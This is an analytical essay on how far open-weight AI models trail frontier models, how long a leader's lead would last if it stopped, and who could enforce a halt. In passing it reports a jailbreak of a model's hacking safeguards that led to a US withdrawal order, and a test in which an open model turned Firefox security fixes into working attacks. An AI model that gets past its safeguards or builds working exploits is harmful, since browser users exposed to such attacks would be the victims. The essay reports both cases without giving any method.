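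Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, even if the leader does nothing. A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in lag, because the frontier rises in steps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, 14 points below Kimi, but was 177 days behind.

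The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also finds when closed models had reached an open model's score, but uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, the best open model on that index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

One likely reason for the difference is that open models do worse on long tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July report from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The older GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable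 in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open model at its release.

The choice of test affects the measured lag in other fields too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, and public questions can end up in training data by accident. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another long lag, about seven months, on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

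| Measurement | What it tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
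| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The three-month figure probably understates how far behind open models are in general. It's still a fair estimate of how long ago the public could first use a closed model with the same overall score.

### What the companies haven't released

All these lags compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag between what two companies have actually built is

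actual lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working for 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot released Kimi 30 days after finishing it. The lag at Kimi's release would then have been 124 days (64 + 90 − 30), almost twice the public figure of 64 days.

Outsiders don't know how long each developer keeps a model private before releasing it. If a follower held its model back longer than the leader did, it would be closer than the release dates suggest. But leaders have more reasons to wait. They may want to use a model for their own research first, or spend longer testing a dangerous ability, while a follower needs attention and customers. The reports of much stronger unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that the lags between public releases understate the real gap.

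### Why knowing the method isn't enough

A follower that learned all of a leader's methods today would still need months to use them. Epoch AI imagines a company that understands a competitor's new model on the day it comes out. If the company's own training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

AI companies, including followers, use most of the computing power they buy for experiments and only a small part for the final training runs of the models they release. Among followers, MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more on experiments than on final training, according to Epoch AI, so they evidently still need to experiment despite copying.

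Followers still need to run experiments because a method seldom works equally well everywhere, as Karpathy found with nanochat's batch size. Optimisers are another example. Researchers long thought that the older optimiser SGD was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam, but later work found that SGD came very close to Adam's performance with the right settings. A follower that copied SGD without those settings would have concluded that it didn't work.

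Data and engineers are scarce too. Reinforcement learning requires large collections of practice problems that a computer can score, and software to run them on many processors at once. A follower can't get all of this by distilling a competitor's answers. Leaders can also outbid followers for staff. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices.

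Followers can get close to the leaders. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Interconnects estimated that the model had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. DeepSeek had come close earlier with R1 by turning to reasoning models unusually quickly. Moonshot did it through large-scale work on known ingredients, including data, network design and practice problems.

### Can copying make up for a ten-fold gap?

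In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay considers whether companies that spend so much less could compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the followers more than the leaders.

Suppose a leader has 10 units of computing power and a follower has 1. Both learn a method that doubles efficiency, so their effective compute rises to 20 and 2. Both can build better models, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower.

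Scarcity gives followers a reason to look for economical methods, and they lose less money when a gamble on a small training run fails. DeepSeek's GRPO shows that they can produce important ideas. But leaders can run more experiments and probably have stronger research teams, so Epoch AI expects leaders to find new methods at least as fast as followers do.

Copying helps leaders as well as followers. Leaders read the academic literature, hire from universities, and can examine open models just as anyone else can. Microsoft, for example, has used DeepSeek's GRPO. A Chinese developer that publishes a good idea may therefore help the companies it is trying to catch up with.

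Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has less to learn from a weaker model's answers. If it triples the follower's efficiency in the example above, the follower has 6 units against the leader's 20, and the gap shrinks from 10-fold to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI reaches roughly the same conclusion, though it admits that a big breakthrough could change the result.

These ratios imply rough lags. If the effective compute behind frontier models grows fourteenfold a year, a tenfold gap equals about ten and a half months of progress, and a 3.3-fold gap about five and a half. The shorter lag is well within the range of measured lags, which gives Epoch AI's argument some support. This check is loose, because a company's whole computing budget isn't the same as the computing power behind one model.

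A company can also waste a large advantage in computing power. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on Epoch's capabilities index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, 86 times fewer. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

### Methods that favour large training runs

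Some methods save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, so they can widen the gap between leaders and followers even when everyone knows them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures the saving with a function f(C). If the old method needs computing power C to reach a result, the new one needs C / f(C). A method that always halves the computing power needed has a constant f(C) of 2, while f(C) rises with C for a scale-dependent method.

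Gundlach and his co-authors trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and compared how quickly each improved with more computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the transformer's saving was about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels and, even for an early type of transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels. Most later refinements of the transformer saved less than half the computing power, and the saving was about the same at every size the team tested.

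A published method can leave a follower much further behind the leader, even if it increases the follower's effective compute. For example, if a method makes 1 unit of computing power worth 2 and 10 units worth 40, a follower with 1 unit doubles its effective compute, while a leader with 10 units quadruples its own. The gap between them grows from ten-fold to twenty-fold.

Scale-dependent methods are also harder for a follower to discover. In small experiments they may seem to help little or even hurt performance, so a company that can't afford large experiments might discard them. The automated searches on small models described earlier can miss them for the same reason.

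The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to a frontier model turns a small error in the measured trend into a large one. The analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact multiples, and it gives followers less reason to expect that published methods alone will let them catch up.

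### Why yesterday's capability gets cheap

The price of AI is nevertheless falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08 of the original cost).

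In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, though the release date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.

Big training runs can still give developers a large advantage. The 13-fold figure measures the yearly fall in the cost of using a model to reach a fixed score, whereas leaders compete to train models that reach new high scores. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after, but by then the leaders would be spending their money on harder tasks.

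The price of a capability falls fastest while it is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, followers help lower the price of AI even if they never lead.

Leaders also cut their own costs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) sees this as one reason open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to.

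Training a model to a given level also takes less and less computation. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of that score with about an eleventh of the computation. At the historical rate of improvement, better methods alone would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. Distillation and better fine-tuning could account for some of the remaining difference, as could an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI also labels speculative.

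For some purposes, the falling price matters more than the lag. A working attack is just as useful to a criminal even if a better closed model exists. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but in a controlled test it turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

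### Z.AI and Moonshot under pressure

Losing access to computing power and to other companies' models may slow followers down. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule, according to a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought new US restrictions on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

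Those restrictions took effect on 19 November. They require licences intended to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Such access matters because China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad to use Nvidia's processors without importing them.

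Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If Moonshot were the only follower and each of its models came out two months behind the frontier, its lag before the next model arrived would grow to eight months with a release every six months, or fourteen with a release every year. In practice, other companies would release models in between, but many of them face the same restrictions.

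The report relies on unnamed sources, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Two people described the missed date, but only one gave the reasons. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's latest release, so ordinary engineering trouble could also have delayed it. The new rule had been in force for only a week, so it is a poor explanation for the delay so far, though it is a reason to expect more. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

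If the account is right, though, it supports the view that know-how alone isn't enough to keep a follower close to the leaders. Both companies already know how to build strong models, and the reported obstacles are training data and computing power. Z.AI may have found a way to get by with less computing power. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Companies short of computing power have a strong incentive to look for such savings.

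### Will automated research widen the gap?

Epoch AI thinks AI-assisted research could widen the gap between leaders and followers even if the difference in their computing power stays the same. A company with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies of a similar AI researcher, and a leader's internal model may also be better than any its followers can use. In April, Epoch AI judged that the benefits of AI-assisted research were noticeable at most, but expected them to become much larger within a few years.

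The opposing argument is that automated research will produce more improvements for followers to copy. Followers might also skip generations of models. If a leader uses one model to build a second, and the second to build a third, a follower that gets access to the third can use it for its own research without having paid to develop the first two. AI agents also make copying faster.

This argument depends heavily on access. A leader can keep its best research model to itself or limit how much outsiders use it, though anyone who stole the weights would get round both measures. Even a follower with full access would need computing power to run the model and the experiments it proposed. And the leader can copy any findings the follower publishes.

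So far, the lag in months has changed little. Epoch AI put it at about three months on average in October 2025 and four in early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models began to improve almost twice as fast over roughly the same period. At least among released models, the leaders' use of AI in research hasn't visibly increased the lag in months.

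When progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability. In early 2026, a four-month lag equaled about 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If automation doubled the pace of progress at the frontier and followers still arrived four months later, they would be about 16 points behind.

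## If the leading developer stopped, how long would its lead last?

A follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the leader stopped today, the follower might need more or less time than that to catch up. This catch-up time is hard to measure because no leading developer has ever stopped, so estimates have to rely on judgement or a model.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The paper is mainly about how long two rival countries could keep up a shared pause, but it begins with the case of a leader that stops alone.

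### A follower that researches and copies

Gan places both developers on a single scale of capability. The follower moves up the scale through its own research and through diffusion, which includes copying the leader's methods and distilling its models. The model uses four quantities:

- G is the gap between the leader and the follower. G₀ is its size when the leader stops.
- a is the distance the follower covers each month through its own research.
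- δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion.
- u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. It equals δG₀/a.

The follower's monthly progress is then

a + δG

If the leading developer stopped, a follower's own research would close the same amount of the gap each month, but diffusion from the leader would close less and less because there would be less left to copy. The lead can therefore last longer than one would expect from the lag.

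Once the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

It follows that G + a/δ shrinks at the constant rate δ, so the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a = 1 + u. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. It was covering a + δG₀ each month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀), which equals u/(δ(1 + u)). Dividing T* by the lag gives

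T* / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so the lead lasts about as long as the lag. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on copying.

Gan assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, so the ratio is 2. u must therefore be about 3.9, since 4.9 × ln(4.9) / 3.9 ≈ 2. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

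If the gap at that moment is 100 units, these figures imply that each month the follower covers 3.4 units through its own research and 13.3% of the remaining gap through diffusion.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
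| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower takes twelve months to close the 100-unit gap, covering 69 units in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six. If it kept up its starting speed of 16.7 units a month, it would close the gap in six months.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader could also slow down and keep some of its research going. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap changes at the rate v − a − δG and moves towards a resting level of

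(v − a) / δ

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, the resting level is below zero, so the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader reaches its goal first. In Gan's paper, that goal is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the example above, a leader that halves its speed to 8.3 units a month still advances faster than the follower can through its own research. The gap shrinks from 100 units towards 37, and the leader stays ahead. But the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months towards about seven, so the leader has less time if it later stops completely.

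If the leader slows to a tenth of its speed, or 1.7 units a month, it progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research. The follower catches up after about 16 months, only four months later than if the leader had stopped.

In Gan's fuller model, computing power doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research. The leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research, but could cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead. The share can be this low because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower's speed with 0.13² ≈ 1.7% of the computing power it usually spends on research.

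If the share is 0.5% and the leader spends a quarter of its computing power on safety, it loses its lead after about 20 months. If the share is 0.85%, the follower catches up just as the leader reaches its goal, after almost four years. At full speed, the leader would reach that goal in 18 months.

### How reliable are the twelve months?

Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group put America's lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The group published no calculation for either figure.

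If both judgements were right, diffusion would therefore have to supply 80% of the follower's progress, but Gan states that he did not measure this share. The share is also very sensitive to the lag. With a catch-up time of twelve months, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

Raschka's three-month lag for the best open model would imply that diffusion supplies about 98% of Chinese developers' progress. That is hard to believe, because they have invented their own methods, such as GRPO. If diffusion supplies 80% and the lag is three months, the catch-up time is only six months. But the true lag could be longer than three months, because the leaders have unreleased models.

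How long the lead lasts also depends on the follower's computing power. The table below gives catch-up times from Gan's fuller model for followers that all start six months behind. The 81% in the top row corresponds to the 80% above. In every row but the last, the follower has been keeping pace with the leader.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
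|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100%, with equal computing power | 4.4 months |

A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months even without copying anything. It needs less than six months because it has more computing power now than the leader had when making the same progress.

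The main example, by contrast, assumes that the follower's own research only matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. Since 2022, China has had about 14% as much AI computing power as America (about 10% of the world's total, against 72%). Under Gan's square-root rule, China's own research would run at √(10/72) ≈ 37% of American speed, which suggests that it would catch up in about eight months.

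This check is rough, because Chinese companies may use their chips less efficiently or spend more of their computing power serving customers. But it suggests a year is towards the high end of what a government should count on.

Gan's model also simplifies how knowledge spreads. In the model, knowledge flows only from the leader to followers, but leaders copy from followers too. Followers may also copy in jumps, as when someone releases a strong open model, and they can't use some of the leader's methods without large amounts of computing power. Gan sets his example at a future point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The forecasters' median estimates for a similar milestone range from 2027 to 2030, so the example may not describe a halt today.

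### Making the lead last longer

A government could try to slow the follower's own research, for example by restricting its access to chips, or slow diffusion through better security. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, slowing either the follower's research or diffusion by 10% would make the lead last about 0.6 months longer.

Larger cuts delay the follower more, though not dramatically. In the fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity, to 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of these measures.

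The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could reduce diffusion, because American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distil and fewer new methods for them to steal. If the American companies also used the time to improve their security, the US might later have a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than if it had kept racing. This is plausible, because theft can erase a lead quickly, but it depends on security improving faster than the Chinese companies catch up.

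### More than one leader

Gan's model has one leader, and the AI Futures Project's estimate covers the United States as a whole. No single company has a comparable lead. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The leaders were also close in October. *The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google was about two and a half months behind.

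Other tests rank the top models differently. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but finds it weak at software engineering.

In the previous generation, the lead also varied by type of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. If Anthropic stopped, it might therefore keep a short lead in some kinds of work even though it had no lead overall.

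If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI carried on, the best publicly available model would be about as good as before, and OpenAI would take the overall lead with its next improvement. Anthropic could release finished models it had held back, which might delay this for a few months, but OpenAI has unreleased models too.

Followers would also catch up with Anthropic sooner than in the single-leader model. In the 100-unit example, diffusion slows because the only leader has stopped. If a second, equally capable leader keeps advancing at its old speed, the followers stay 100 units behind it and keep gaining 13.3 units a month from diffusion, so they reach the stopped company's level in six months instead of twelve.

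If Anthropic stopped, other developers would probably slow down a little, since they could no longer copy its new ideas or distil its next model. But they could still learn from OpenAI, Google and the open models, so the effect would be much smaller than if every American company stopped.

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped together, another developer might soon pass them. If Google were still two and a half months behind and had as much computing power as either of them, it would catch up in a little over two months, according to Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing. The twelve-month estimate applies only if someone can make all the leading American companies stop together.

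## Does anyone now have the power to halt improvement across the field?

No company or government can halt improvement across the field today. The US government comes closest, since most of the leading developers and chip designers are American. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening. But a halt would have to stop the work that raises AI capability, and the order left Anthropic free to train new models and didn't apply to anyone else.

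### A single developer

A developer can stop its own training runs and shut down its own service whenever it likes. Many developers have published safety frameworks that describe what they will do if their models become dangerous. Several of these frameworks let the company relax its rules if its rivals carry on.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its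 highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could bring Meta's own model below that level.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its best model was roughly tied with OpenAI's in November, so Anthropic could reasonably have judged that it wasn't leading.

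Each of these clauses makes sense for the company that wrote it, because pausing alone achieves little. Together they allow every company to continue because another has continued. A promise to stop once certain rivals had stopped would be more useful, since several companies could make it at the same time.

### Developers acting together

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to stop together, the developers behind them would need months to catch up. But the agreement might be illegal, because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors not to build better products fairly clearly restrains trade.

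US antitrust law might prohibit AI companies from agreeing to pause together, even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction, but the Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that justified a joint pause by the dangers of racing would be making much the same argument.

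Competing developers have legally safer options. They can agree on technical safety standards, as long as the standards aren't a cover for limiting output, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law that makes everyone stop. The Justice Department can also announce in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but state governments and private parties could still sue. No court has ruled on a joint pause in AI development, so the legal risk is hard to judge.

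The closest the companies came to joint action in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document with President Trump on 29 September. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

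1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

All four layers assume that the companies will keep building models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

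The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use these meetings to discuss a pause, but an accord with the president can't exempt them from antitrust law. The accord also leaves out Amazon and every Chinese developer.

### The US government and the June withdrawal

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

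The government apparently believed that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new deployments by frontier developers. Development could still have continued under that standard.

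On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, it returned with a new safety filter that the department's own AI laboratory had tested.

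One letter kept a model from hundreds of millions of people for 19 days. The government didn't need much internal agreement to send it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to.

Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone could download, so no government could withdraw it with a letter. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this and two other launches as responses to the American order. Z.AI can't have built a model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and the advertising. GLM-5.2 was also months behind the best closed models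 in cybersecurity, so it wasn't a full replacement for Fable.

The order came closest to slowing development through its effect on Anthropic's staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals keeps most engineers from using their own models. That conclusion is probably exaggerated, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. Still, a company that uses its best model for research would lose time if even a large minority of its researchers couldn't use it.

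### Was the order legal?

The letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an export that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends such "is-informed" letters to chip companies, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

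The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt it. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet never sees its weights, design or code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS treated remote use of software as outside its control in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control such use.

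The Commerce Department could respond that distillation lets foreign companies extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but export rules don't treat showing a foreigner the compiled program as an export of the source code.

The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation can be cheap and very effective, as DeepSeek's small models showed. But the rules define technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Training on a model's answers transfers some of its abilities without revealing how that model was trained, so the distillation argument doesn't fit that definition well.

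On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The courts had less reason to decide the case once the models were available again. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most judicial review, so the government could probably send another letter and get results long before a court ruled on it.

### A voluntary framework with pressure behind it

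Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to leave such decisions to the companies. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing AI models.

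In practice, companies have had good reasons to cooperate voluntarily. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. Steptoe counts about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

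The framework concerns who gets a model and when, whatever its exact terms. A developer that waits 30 days to release a model can use it during that time to build the next one. The delay might even help the developer against its competitors, who can't study or distil the model until they can use it.

No US statute clearly allows the president to order American companies to stop training models. Congress could pass one, and it would be far more useful for imposing a halt than export controls, which the government has to interpret broadly to cover even the use of a model.

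### China and the European Union

The Chinese government has firmer legal control over AI products. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and that the agency can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. These rules cover public services, so a company can research an unreleased model without registering it.

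The Chinese government also has influence that doesn't depend on those rules. It holds shares with special rights in some leading AI companies. When the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Companies that give up better chips at the government's request would probably also stop a training run if asked, but this is an inference, because no such request has become public.

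A Chinese halt would deprive followers elsewhere of a regular source of new weights and methods, because Chinese companies supply most of the best open models. American companies could continue without much difficulty.

The European Union has a detailed law but no leading developer of its own. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

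These powers apply to models on the European market. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market, and a company that objects to the rules can sell its models elsewhere. Europe is a large market, so the Commission can influence how American companies test their models, but it can't stop them from training new ones.

The act's computation threshold can also miss models that matter. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a threshold set when larger training runs were the main source of progress. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with a little over half the threshold amount of computation. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

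### Chip makers and cloud providers

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the smallest circuits. Any of these companies could cause a severe shortage by refusing to sell. Cloud providers could act even faster by closing a customer's account.

Chip and cloud suppliers have little reason to enforce a halt. They make their money by supplying AI developers, and a company that broke its contracts to stop a customer's research would invite a lawsuit. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, so one of the suppliers needed to enforce a halt is itself a leading developer.

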